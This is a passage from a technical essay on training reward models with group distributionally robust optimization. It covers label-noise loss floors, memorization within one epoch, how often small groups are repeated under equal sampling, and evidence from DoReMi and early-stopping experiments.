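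A model can get below the floor on the training pairs by learning which particular labels go against the majority view. In the running example, these would be 12,800 of the 80,000 pairs, and 128 of the 800 in the smallest group. To bring the loss on such a pair down to 0.01, the model has to score the response most people would reject 4.6 higher than the other, and nothing it has learned about good responses in general will produce that margin.

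The table shows how the floor changes with the reliability of the labels.

| Labels matching the majority view | Loss floor | Best margin | Contrary labels among 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.56 | 1.10 | 200 |
| 84% | 0.44 | 1.66 | 128 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 2.94 | 40 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 4.60 | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | 0 |

Some pairs are certainly harder to judge than others. At the other extreme from equal difficulty, labelers might agree completely on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, but the floor on the loss would be 0.54 × 0.69, or 0.37. If labelers are independent and interchangeable, equal difficulty gives the highest possible floor for this agreement rate and the all-or-nothing split gives the lowest, so the actual floor lies between the two.

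The two assumptions differ more in the accuracy they imply. If all comparisons were equally difficult, the best possible model would match 84% of new labels. If all disagreement came from random choices, it would match only 73%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferences of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, which would be close to the maximum under the second assumption but well below it under the first.

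Other simplifications affect the estimate. A separate set of labelers, whose judgments weren't used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time, which would lower the equal-difficulty floor to 0.39. Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied responses before training, which probably removed some of the hardest comparisons. Labelers may also disagree because they have different tastes, and a model could predict some of that disagreement if it can guess from the prompt who wrote the label. The floor can also differ between groups with different noise levels, so a figure for the whole dataset may be wrong for the smallest group.

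Despite these uncertainties, the floor gives developers a rough test for memorization. If the equal-difficulty estimate held for the smallest group in the running example, chance variation in the labels would move the best possible model's average loss by only about 0.02. A training loss of 0.30 on those 800 pairs would then mean the model had memorized some labels. A training loss of 0.50 would not rule out memorization, because a model that generalizes poorly can memorize some labels and still have a loss above the floor.

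### Synthetic, filtered and soft labels

Labels from a language model can have a much lower floor. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, its labels contain no random noise, and a reward model could in principle learn to predict every one of them, even those that are wrong. For example, a judge that always favors longer responses is biased, but the bias is consistent, so it doesn't raise the floor.

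Filtering lowers the floor by removing pairs on which judges disagree. If it raised the share of labels matching the majority view from 84% to 95%, the floor would fall from 0.44 to 0.20. A lower floor may be one reason a second epoch did less harm in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, who used machine-labeled and curated data. They didn't test this explanation, and testing it would require varying label noise and the number of epochs separately.

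*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained reward models of 44 million parameters for five epochs without label noise and reports only minor variation in their validation loss. Either the clean labels or the models' small size could explain this, since they have less than a hundredth of the parameters of the InstructGPT reward model.

Soft labels work differently. A hard label records only which response won, while a soft label gives a probability that it is better. With a soft label p, the loss on a pair becomes

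−p × log σ(m) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(m))

where m is the margin. This loss is lowest when σ(m) equals p, so the best margin is finite unless p is 0 or 1. In its second stage, Cohere used a label of 0.999 for its most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted pairs that were tied. The first has a minimum loss of 0.008, at a margin of 6.9. The second has a minimum of 0.69, at a margin of zero. Other labels reflected how strongly people preferred a response, or came from an ensemble of models.

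The minimum loss on a soft-labeled pair is above zero, and a model can reach that minimum by memorizing the soft label. If it did this for every pair, changing the group weights could not lower any group's training loss further. A developer checking whether a model has fitted soft-labeled training data therefore has to subtract each pair's minimum loss from its training loss.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses soft labels to limit overfitting over several epochs. In each epoch, it updates the reward model on the current labels, then updates the labels using the model's predicted probabilities. This is meant to let pairs that are well represented in the data change the rewards substantially, while rarely seen pairs change them little. The method limits memorization, but it could also limit learning that the developer wants for a small group.

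### Training loss before and after an update

Training software normally logs the loss on each batch before the model updates on that batch. In the first epoch, the model has not yet trained on those pairs. If the pairs are independent and in random order, the logged loss therefore estimates the current model's loss on new pairs, with some noise because the batch is small.

A loss curve from a single epoch therefore can't show how closely the model fits its training data. Even if every update made the model memorize its batch, the next batch would consist of new pairs, and the logged loss would stay high. The curve also combines losses from many versions of the model, so the average over the epoch includes the early steps, when the model had learned very little.

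To measure the fit, a developer has to run the finished model on the training pairs again, without updating it. Suppose that in the running example the logged loss averages 0.57 over the last 100 steps, the loss on new test pairs is also 0.57, and the finished model's loss on all 80,000 training pairs is 0.48 (all invented figures). The generalization gap is then 0.09, which is what the model has retained about particular training pairs. The logged curve would not show this gap.

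Taking the same measurement for each group would show whether the model fits some groups more closely than others. This means running the model over the training pairs again without calculating gradients, so it takes less compute than another epoch of training.

A second epoch reveals the gap without a separate evaluation, because it repeats pairs the model has already trained on once. If the model fit those particular pairs after one exposure, the logged loss drops suddenly at the boundary between epochs. A general improvement in the model would instead lower the loss gradually and also improve the validation results.

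### Memorization after one exposure

Verhoeven and colleagues saw the training loss of their reward models drop sharply at the end of each epoch, while validation results were best after the first. Their 1-billion-parameter model had therefore retained something about individual pairs after seeing them once, even though they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cite earlier evidence that language models memorize more as they get larger, so a larger reward model may retain more from one exposure.

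A reward model has far more parameters than training pairs, so it has room for this information. Memorization in one epoch is limited by how much a single update can store in the parameters and how much of that remains after later updates.

For plain gradient descent with small steps, the effect of an update on the margin of pair i is approximately

change in mᵢ = (η / B) × Σⱼ σ(−mⱼ) × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

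Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of pairs in the batch, and gᵢ is the gradient of pair i's margin with respect to the parameters. The sum runs over all pairs j in the batch. The term where j equals i is the pair's effect on itself. The other terms come from pairs with similar gradients, such as pairs with the same difference in quality or length. These shared effects also help the model rank new pairs.

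With one epoch and a batch size of 64, a pair gets this direct boost once, at one sixty-fourth of the strength it would have in a batch of its own. Later updates can reinforce or undo it. If the learning rate falls during the run, as it did for InstructGPT, pairs near the end get smaller boosts, but fewer later updates can undo them. Most developers use Adam or a similar optimizer instead, so the formula describes the mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect.

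Training on a pair once can noticeably lower its loss without fitting it closely. If one exposure raises the pair's margin from 0 to 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. That drop would be easy to see at the start of the second epoch, but the loss would still be far from zero.

The collapse that Cohere reported in the second epoch is ambiguous in the same way. It shows that repeating the data is harmful, which Cohere attributes to memorization. But if the first epoch had already brought the loss on every hard-labeled pair close to zero, the gradients in the second epoch would have been tiny and the model should have changed little. The collapse therefore suggests that the model still had a good deal left to fit after one pass. This argument is weaker if the optimizer was Adam, which can turn small gradients into sizeable updates.

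### What reward models memorize over several epochs

The fit after several epochs indicates the most that one epoch is likely to achieve under the same recipe. Verhoeven and colleagues measured it for individual pairs, using what they call counterfactual memorization. They trained reward models on 25 subsets of the same data, with each pair in 20 of them. A pair's counterfactual memorization is the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the recorded preference, minus the average from the models that weren't. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.55, for example, it is 0.40.

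After training, the models gave a high probability to the recorded preference in most training pairs. They usually did so even when the pair was left out of training, and large differences between the two probabilities were rare. Much of the fit therefore came from patterns that carried over to other pairs, and a smaller part came from memorizing individual pairs.

The models tended to memorize pairs in which a person strongly preferred one response, not mainly the difficult pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models were increasing the margins on pairs they already ranked correctly, which lowers the average loss but does little for a group of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. One of the two datasets recorded the strength of each preference, and the training loss used this information, which may have strengthened the pattern there.

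Another result is closer to the mechanism behind interpolation collapse. The responses in the same dataset came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favor the style of some of them. When a person had chosen a response from a less favored model, the reward models did somewhat worse on the pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they hadn't. They apparently used style as a shortcut and memorized some of the exceptions. This happened over three epochs, so it shows that reward models can behave this way but not that one epoch is enough.

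Singhal and colleagues found a much looser fit. They averaged each training pair's margin over the second to fifth epochs, and most of these averages were close to zero. The margins also changed little over time. Their reward models were therefore far from interpolating most of the training data even after several epochs, and it is very unlikely that they were closer after one.

The two studies used different datasets, models and training settings, so they don't show why one set of models fitted its data so much more closely. Together they suggest that a reward model is unlikely to reach near-zero training loss after a single epoch on noisy human preferences. The evidence is weaker for a very large reward model trained on clean synthetic labels, because the loss floor is low and the model may retain more each time it sees an example. To tell how far such a model is from interpolation, one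 has to measure the finished model's training loss on each group after the epoch.

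## The argument that one epoch prevents the collapse

If one epoch leaves a reward model far from interpolation, the case for group DRO runs as follows.

1. The collapse requires near-zero training loss in every group.
2. In a true single pass, every example is new to the model when training computes its gradient, so the gradient estimates the loss on new data.
3. The group losses therefore stay above zero, and the group weights keep changing the updates.
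4. So group DRO keeps its advantage over ERM.

The first statement follows from the definition of the collapse. The claim about new examples is probabilistic and holds under fairly simple conditions. The conclusion is the weakest part, because a method can avoid the collapse and still do no better than ERM.

### Why a single pass measures the loss on new data

Suppose that step t of training draws a preference pair z_t from group g. The parameters at that point, θ_{t−1}, depend only on the pairs that training used earlier. If z_t is independent of those pairs, it is also independent of the parameters. Averaging over the possible draws of z_t then gives

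E[ℓ(θ_{t−1}; z_t)] = L_g(θ_{t−1})

E[∇ℓ(θ_{t−1}; z_t)] = ∇L_g(θ_{t−1})

Here ℓ is the loss on a single pair and L_g is the expected loss on new pairs from the group. The loss on one pair is a very noisy estimate of L_g, but it isn't systematically too low, however large the model is.

Like the loss logged during a first epoch, these equations require independent pairs in random order, so they stop holding when a pair repeats. Suppose training on a pair once raises its margin from 0 to 0.5, but raises the margins of similar unseen pairs from 0 to only 0.1. On the second visit, the pair's loss is 0.47, while the loss on new pairs is 0.64. Group DRO would then base its weights on an estimate that is 0.17 too low.

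Even with new pairs, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues introduces a small distortion, because it raises a group's weight using the loss on the current pair and then applies the new weight to that pair's gradient. In the earlier single-update example, the weight rose from 0.25 to 0.275, so the pair's gradient counted 10% more than under the old weight. The distortion shrinks with the step size η_q.

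### What happens if the losses approach zero

Interpolation collapse depends on a gap between the training losses that set the group weights and the losses on new examples. In a true single pass, those training losses estimate the loss on new examples, so apart from sampling error, they can't be low in a group where the model does badly on new examples.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on the losses staying above zero. If a reward model trained on clean synthetic labels brought all these losses close to zero in one pass, the group weights would hardly change. But the model would also rank new pairs well in every group, so group DRO would have little left to improve.

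With noisy labels, the losses stay well above zero anyway. For the weights to change, though, the losses must also differ between groups. After one draw from each of two groups g and h, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of

exp(η_q × (ℓ_g − ℓ_h))

With losses of 0.90 and 0.62 and η_q = 0.1, the factor is 1.028. If the two groups have the same expected loss, the ratio of their weights fluctuates only by chance, but the existing weights still scale the updates. Weights have more influence when margins are small, and most of the margins Singhal and colleagues measured were close to zero, so group weights should still have a strong effect after one epoch.

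### Theory for fresh samples

Separate theoretical work studies how many examples a learner needs to do well on several distributions at once. It usually assumes that the learner can request a new, independent example from any group at any time, as *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) sets out. A true single pass meets the requirement that examples be new and independent.

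For a convex loss, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the average of the parameters over T draws. The expected difference between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one is at most

2m × √(10 × (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

where m is the number of groups and B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. If every draw is new, the bound applies to the loss on new data. If the draws come repeatedly from a fixed dataset, it applies only to the training loss.

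The bound is too loose to be useful for the running example. For a linear reward model with margins between -3 and 3, four groups and 80,000 new pairs, the bound is about 0.41. An untrained model that gives both responses in every pair the same score has a loss of 0.69 in every group. If label noise puts the lowest achievable worst-group loss at 0.44, the untrained model is 0.25 above it, which is already closer than the 0.41 the theorem guarantees after a full epoch. The theorem shows that group DRO approaches the right solution with enough new data, but not that one epoch is enough.

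Later work lowers the number of examples required. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, treat training as a game in which one player chooses the model to minimize the loss and the other chooses the group weights to maximize it. To update the model, their algorithm needs one new example from the current mixture of groups. To update the weights, it needs an example from each of the n groups, but it can use the same n examples for n steps in a row. It therefore needs about two new examples per step, however many groups there are. For convex losses, the total number of examples is of the order of

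(D C² + n C² log(n/δ)) / ε²

where D measures the size of the parameter space, C is the largest possible loss, δ is the allowed probability of failure and ε is the allowed excess in worst-group loss. Each extra group adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) reports subtle problems with dependence between samples in that analysis. It presents an algorithm that uses one example per step and needs on the order of m log m / ε² examples in total. In the bound of Sagawa and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. The 2023 paper attributes this larger number to drawing all groups equally often.

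These savings depend on choosing which group to sample during training, but most developers train on preference data collected beforehand. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023), a learner with a fixed dataset needs at least on the order of dk/ε² examples, where d measures the complexity of the model class and k is the number of groups. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) reduces this to roughly (d + k)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, with about √k rounds of data collection. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, dk is 4,000 and d + k is 1,004. A developer who commissions labels in a few batches could get some of this benefit by requesting more pairs from the groups on which the model performs worst.

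The theorems for group DRO require a convex loss, so they cover a linear reward model on fixed features but not a full transformer. Reward model training also typically uses dozens of pairs per step, while *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) notes that existing group DRO methods process either one example per step or one from each group. The estimates in a single pass are unbiased for any batch size, whether or not the loss is convex, but this doesn't show that training will find a good solution.

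### Results after one to three epochs

The closest experimental test is in the original group DRO paper. Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks to convergence and also, with the other settings unchanged, stopped the image networks after one epoch and BERT after three, the number its developers had suggested. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Epochs | Training, ERM | Training, group DRO | Test, ERM | Test, group DRO |
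|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1 | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all three datasets, including the two on which it had no clear advantage at convergence. Its average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than ERM's. On MultiNLI, the worst-group advantage of 11.7 points is more than five times its standard error.

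Short training didn't help ERM. Its worst-group test accuracy on the two image datasets was far below the 60.0% and 41.1% it reached at convergence, and on MultiNLI it was about the same as at convergence. The image networks apparently learned the shortcut first and fitted some of the exceptions later, so stopping early left ERM relying more on the shortcut. Group DRO gave the exceptions more weight from the start.

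In the one-epoch runs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is higher on the test set than on the training set. A likely explanation is that the training figures are running averages over the epoch and include early predictions, made when the network had learned little. If so, they don't measure how well the finished network fits its training images. On MultiNLI, by contrast, ERM's worst-group accuracy after three epochs was 12.6 points higher in training than in testing, so the network had probably begun to memorize.

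The MultiNLI result also shows that group DRO can keep an advantage when examples are repeated. Every group's training accuracy was still well below 100% after three epochs, which was apparently enough to avoid the collapse. Training on new examples is one way to avoid it, but stopping early enough on repeated examples can also work.

Group DRO's advantage on the image datasets would be smaller against a better-trained ERM network. An epoch on Waterbirds is only 38 steps, so the ERM network had barely begun to learn. When Sagawa and colleagues used validation data to choose the stopping point and the strength of the ℓ2 penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ERM and 91.4% with group DRO. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmark figures of 69.1% for ERM and 78.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds,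 and 62.6% and 89.0% on CelebA. Group DRO is ahead in every case, but its lead on Waterbirds ranges from about 10 to 79 points depending on the tuning.

Sagawa and colleagues caution that early stopping is hard to study rigorously, partly because the group losses are still changing when training ends. Stopping somewhat earlier or later could therefore change which group is worst.

### Resampling instead of reweighting

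Haghtalab and colleagues repeated the early-stopping experiments, but their results add little independent support. Five of their six worst-group accuracies for ERM and group DRO match the original figures to the decimal, and the sixth is 85.8% instead of 86.0%. Independent training runs would normally differ more.

They also tested a version that samples high-loss groups more often instead of scaling their gradients. With the original long training schedule, resampling reached 88.9% worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, compared with 41.7% for standard group DRO, and 70.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.6%. Their table covers only test results, so it doesn't show whether the resampled networks had fitted every group. Even so, the collapse may depend on how an algorithm applies the group weights as well as on how long it trains.

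In the early-stopped run on MultiNLI, resampling had a worst-group accuracy of only 43.1%, compared with 66.0% for ERM and 77.7% for standard group DRO. Of the settings tested, this one most resembles reward model training, because it fine-tunes a pretrained transformer on text for a few epochs. The result is for a single dataset, but it means that a method's success after long training doesn't reliably predict its performance after a short run.

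### Group DRO in language model pretraining

Language model pretraining is a larger-scale test of this argument. The model learns to predict the next token, and because text is partly unpredictable, its loss can't approach zero. Developers also usually train on each document only once. If avoiding near-zero loss were enough for group DRO to work well, it should work well in pretraining.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) applied group DRO to The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains such as Wikipedia, GitHub and court opinions. They first trained a reference model with ERM on the default mix of domains, then trained a proxy model of the same size with group DRO. The group losses were excess losses, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. They averaged the domain weights over the proxy's training run and used the averages as sampling rates to train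 a new main model in the ordinary way.

The procedure produces two models to compare with ERM on the default mix. The table gives each model's loss on held-out text from its worst domain, in nats per token.

| Parameters | ERM, default mix | Proxy trained with group DRO | Main model, resampled mix | Domains where the proxy beat ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 | 19 of 22 |
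| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 | 0 of 22 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 | 0 of 22 |

Group DRO improved the worst domain at the smallest size and made it worse at the other three. Interpolation collapse can't explain the declines, because the losses were around 2. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, but a deficit in all 22 domains at three model sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

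The objective doesn't explain the failure either, which suggests a problem with the optimization. A model with the reference model's parameters would have zero excess loss in every domain. The three larger proxies did worse in every domain than the ERM baseline, which used the same mix as the reference model, so they ended up with a worse solution to group DRO's own objective than ERM had already found.

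Xie and colleagues suspect that reweighting is the cause. Their proxy drew from all 22 domains equally often and scaled the gradients by the domain weights. At 280 million parameters, a collection of web pages had an average weight of 61% but supplied only about 23 of the 512 examples in each batch. A small part of the batch therefore determined most of the update, which makes the updates noisier. This can't fully explain the trend with size, because the 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse relative to its baseline even though its highest average weight was only 33%. Xie and colleagues suggest resampling for larger models, but they didn't test it, and the early-stopped MultiNLI result is a reason for caution.

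Group DRO worked better as a method for choosing a data mix. An 8-billion-parameter main model trained with domain weights from the 280-million-parameter proxy had a loss of 1.46 in its worst domain, compared with 1.71 for the default mix, and it improved in all 22 domains. The equivalent for a reward model would be to find group weights with a small model and then train the large one on pairs sampled at those rates.

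The reference model was essential. When Xie and colleagues found the weights using plain losses, as standard group DRO does, the resulting 280-million-parameter main model had a loss of 2.66 in its worst domain, compared with 2.39 under ERM. Plain losses put more weight on domains whose text is inherently hard to predict, even if more training there helps little. Preference pairs with noisier labels could get more weight for the same reason. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes tDRO, a method that applies the approach to fine-tuning language models and also measures each domain's loss relative to a reference model.

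### Noisy weights in a short run

The DoReMi results also bear on whether the group weights keep changing usefully. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DoReMi's weights oscillate violently throughout training, attributes this to noisy loss estimates in one-pass training, and proposes a method with smoother weights. Xie and colleagues found that the weights changed quickly at first and became fairly stable after 50,000 of 200,000 steps, but they plotted smoothed values, which would hide rapid oscillation.

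The same noise would affect a reward model. In the running example, a batch contains about 16 pairs from each group. With the label noise assumed earlier, the losses of individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a group's average loss has a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.21. The expected losses of the two worst groups are 0.90 and 0.62, so they would appear in the wrong order in about one batch in ten.

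Group DRO adds up these signals over many steps, so most of the noise cancels out if the step size is small. With η_q = 0.1, a chance difference of 0.21 changes the ratio of two weights by about 2%, compared with 23% at DoReMi's step size of 1. But a small step size also makes the weights respond more slowly, and an epoch in the running example lasts only 1,250 steps.

Some later methods target this instability. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that outliers tend to dominate worst-case objectives, and it combines distributionally robust training with statistics that limit the outliers' influence. Other successors drop the worst-case objective. According to *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), DoGE optimizes the average loss across domains and has worked with proxy models of up to 124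 million parameters. These methods mostly aim to find a good mix of data, so they don't show whether a large model trained directly with group DRO would beat ERM.

### From these tasks to reward models

CelebA is the closest match in size to the running example. One epoch takes about 1,270 steps on CelebA and 1,250 in the running example, and the smallest group makes up 0.9% and 1% of the data, respectively. The main difference is the strength of the shortcut. After one epoch on CelebA, ERM classified 25.0% of the worst group correctly, while the reward models of Zhao and colleagues ranked about half of the shorter-preferred pairs correctly after one epoch. Group DRO gained 63 points on CelebA, which is impossible when ERM is already near 50%.

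Label noise makes the collapse less likely, but it also limits the accuracy any method can reach. ERM reaches an average test accuracy of about 94% on each of the two image datasets, so their labels must be much more predictable than human preferences. A reward model could therefore avoid the collapse and still gain only a few points of accuracy on its worst group.

Reward models are also much larger than the networks in the early-stopping experiments. ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters and the BERT model about 110 million, while many reward models have several billion. Size may affect how well the optimization works, though a single pass still measures the loss on new data. In pretraining, group DRO's results relative to ERM got worse as the models grew from 280 million to 1 billion parameters. That trend may not extend to reward models, which start from pretrained parameters and train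 for far fewer steps on fewer groups.

MultiNLI is the closest of the three tasks to reward modeling, since BERT also compares two pieces of text, but its result comes from three epochs. No published experiment appears to have repeated the one-epoch comparison between ERM and group DRO on a large language model. The evidence that group DRO will keep its advantage in a reward model is therefore limited to one-epoch results for images and a three-epoch result for a small language model, and the pretraining results suggest the opposite.

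Preference data can also violate the assumption of independence. If a developer spreads comparisons that share a response across batches, the model may have already trained on both responses in a new pair, which would explain the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw within one epoch. Keeping all comparisons for a prompt in the same batch solves this problem, because they then contribute to a single update. This batching doesn't prevent the repetition that group DRO causes by drawing from a group of 800 pairs as often as from one of 46,400.

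## Small groups can be repeated many times within one epoch

Suppose that one epoch of group DRO makes n draws and picks each of the m groups equally often. A group of n_g examples then receives n/m of the draws. On average, each example in the group comes up

n / (m × n_g)

times. This is the group's number of effective passes. In the running example, the 800 coding pairs with shorter preferred responses get 80,000 / (4 × 800) = 25 effective passes in a nominal single epoch.

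The table gives the figures for all four groups, assuming that training picks pairs at random within a group and can pick the same pair again at any time.

| Group | Pairs | Effective passes | Pairs that never come up | Draws that repeat an earlier pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, longer response preferred | 46,400 | 0.43 | 65% | 19% |
| Chat, shorter response preferred | 31,200 | 0.64 | 53% | 26% |
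| Coding, longer response preferred | 1,600 | 12.5 | 0% | 92% |
| Coding, shorter response preferred | 800 | 25 | 0% | 96% |

The epoch covers only about 33,400 of the 80,000 pairs and repeats the coding pairs many times.

A batch of 64 contains about 16 pairs from the smallest group, so training has drawn from that group about 800 times after only 50 of the 1,250 steps. At that point, the chance that the next draw is a pair the model hasn't trained on is 37%, and after 150 steps it is 5%. For most of the run, the smallest group's losses therefore don't measure how well the model handles new pairs.

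A larger dataset with the same proportions doesn't reduce the number of passes. When an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has examples, the formula becomes 1/(m × p_g), where p_g is the group's share of the data. With ten times as much data, each pair in the 1% group would still come up 25 times, although 8,000 pairs would represent the group better than 800.

### Sampling in the early-stopped experiments

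On the datasets of Sagawa and colleagues, the formula gives 4,795 / (4 × 56) ≈ 21 effective passes per epoch for waterbirds on land and 162,770 / (4 × 1,387) ≈ 29 for blond men in CelebA. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups gets 206,175 / (6 × 1,521) ≈ 23 per epoch, or 68 over three epochs.

These figures apply to the early-stopped runs only if those runs sampled groups equally. The published algorithm does so, as does the version reprinted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), and the convergence proof assumes that every group supplies an equal share of the examples. In the instructions for Sagawa and colleagues' code, every example command for group DRO turns on "reweight_groups", which makes the code sample groups equally. The MultiNLI command runs for three epochs, the length of the early-stopped run, while the image commands are for the long runs of 50 and 300 epochs.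 But Sagawa and colleagues write that they used the same settings when they stopped early, so the one-epoch runs almost certainly sampled groups equally too, although the paper doesn't state this outright.

MillionTrees, a software package for machine learning on tree data, includes example code for such sampling. The code weights each example by one over the size of its group and draws as many examples as the dataset contains. It samples with replacement because, according to a comment in the code, it would otherwise run out of minority examples. The group loader in WILDS, a collection of benchmark datasets, also samples groups uniformly by default, while its standard loader for ERM shuffles the data, according to the WILDS *Get started* guide.

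If the one-epoch runs did repeat their smallest groups 21 and 29 times, group DRO kept a large advantage despite the repetition. The network still did well on new photographs of blond men after training on the same 1,387 about 29 times each. But those runs then provide little evidence about the benefit of new examples, because almost every draw from the smallest group was a repeat. Group DRO more likely worked because training stopped before the network had fitted the data closely. Preference labels are noisier than hair-color labels, so repetition gives a reward model more errors to memorize.

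### Equal sampling with fixed weights

Sampling groups equally can help even without group DRO's changing weights. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for all three datasets in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned each method on validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling, fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
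| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling, which repeats small groups, accounts on its own for most of the improvement over ERM on the image datasets but provides no benefit on MultiNLI. It accounts for 24.3 of the 27.7 percentage points gained on Waterbirds and 35.5 of the 41.1 gained on CelebA.

If group DRO and fixed weights both sampled groups equally on MultiNLI, they repeated the smallest group equally often per epoch, so repetition alone can't explain why only fixed weights failed. Group DRO can offset repetition by shrinking the group's updates. Relative to ERM, the total weight an example receives over an epoch is its number of effective passes times m × q_g, which equals q_g / p_g. For the smallest MultiNLI group, this total is 23 when all group weights are equal. If group DRO lowered that group's weight to 0.02, the total would fall to 2.7, even though each example would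 still come up 23 times.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In a constructed example with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimizing any fixed weighting of the two losses leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

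### Repetition distorts the group weights

For a small group, the losses that set the group weights are soon measured on pairs the model has already trained on. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.40 on the 800 coding pairs it keeps revisiting, but 0.90 on new coding pairs. Suppose also that its loss on chat pairs with shorter preferred responses is 0.62, and that repetition has hardly affected this loss.

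With η_q = 0.1 and 100 draws from each group, losses on new pairs would multiply the ratio of the coding group's weight to the chat group's by exp(10 × 0.28), or about 16. The losses that the algorithm uses instead multiply it by exp(10 × −0.22), or about 0.11, so the coding group's weight falls relative to the chat group's even though the model does worst on coding.

The cause is the same generalization gap that makes group DRO ineffective under interpolation collapse. Here, though, the gap causes harm while losses are still well above zero, and it can do so in one small group when the model has seen most of the chat pairs once or not at all.

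The distortion also limits memorization. As the group's weight falls, each repeated pair changes the model less, so its training loss falls more slowly. Fixed weights don't limit memorization this way, which may be why they did worse than group DRO on MultiNLI. But lowering the group's weight doesn't improve the loss on new pairs.

### Plain shuffling with loss weights

A developer can use each pair only once by shuffling the data as in ERM and weighting the losses, instead of drawing small groups more often. To give the smallest group a quarter of the total weight, each of its pairs must count 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 times as much as under ERM.

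LaBonte and colleagues note that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation. This is true of the gradient at fixed parameters, but the parameters change between repeated draws. A simplified calculation shows the difference, assuming that an ordinary update on a pair raises its own margin m by 0.2 × σ(−m) and that updates on other pairs don't change it. The first pair in the table starts at a margin of 0. The second starts at −1.66, the margin of a contrary label under the best model for labels that match the majority view 84% of the time.

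| Training on the pair | First pair: margin | First pair: loss | Contrary label: margin | Contrary label: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.69 | −1.66 | 1.83 |
| One ordinary update | 0.10 | 0.64 | −1.49 | 1.69 |
| 25 ordinary updates | 1.52 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| One update at 25 times the strength | 2.50 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 0.08 |

A single ordinary update hardly changes the model's margin on the contrary pair, but either one large update or repeated draws of the pair make the model rank it according to the wrong label. The large update has the bigger effect because it uses a gradient computed before the model had fitted the pair at all. Each repeated draw starts from a higher margin, so it has a smaller effect than the one before.

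Later updates on other pairs can reverse this order. With plain shuffling, a pair comes up halfway through the run on average, which leaves 625 steps that can undo what the model learned from it. A pair that comes up 25 times has usually had its latest update within the last 50 steps or so. Many developers also clip gradients to cap the size of each update, and this would weaken one very large gradient more than 25 ordinary ones.

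Plain shuffling fixes the measurement problem if the pairs are independent, because the single-pass argument then holds for every group. The heavy gradients can still cause overfitting to the minority group, but group DRO may be able to respond, because high loss on new pairs raises that group's weight.

The drawback is uneven batches. With plain shuffling, 53% of the batches in the running example contain no pair from the smallest group. When a batch does contain one, that pair carries about a third of the batch's total weight, so one wrong label can strongly affect the update.

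A developer must also decide what to do with the weight of an absent group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies group DRO to medical scans, treats the loss of an absent group as zero. In the running example, this would give the smallest group an average recorded loss of 0.47 × 0.90 = 0.43, less than the 0.45 of the largest chat group, so the group with the highest loss would look like one of the easiest. The same rule is harmless in the original algorithm because equal sampling leaves out every group equally often. *STaR-DRO* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping a moving average of each group's loss and carrying the old value forward when the group is absent.

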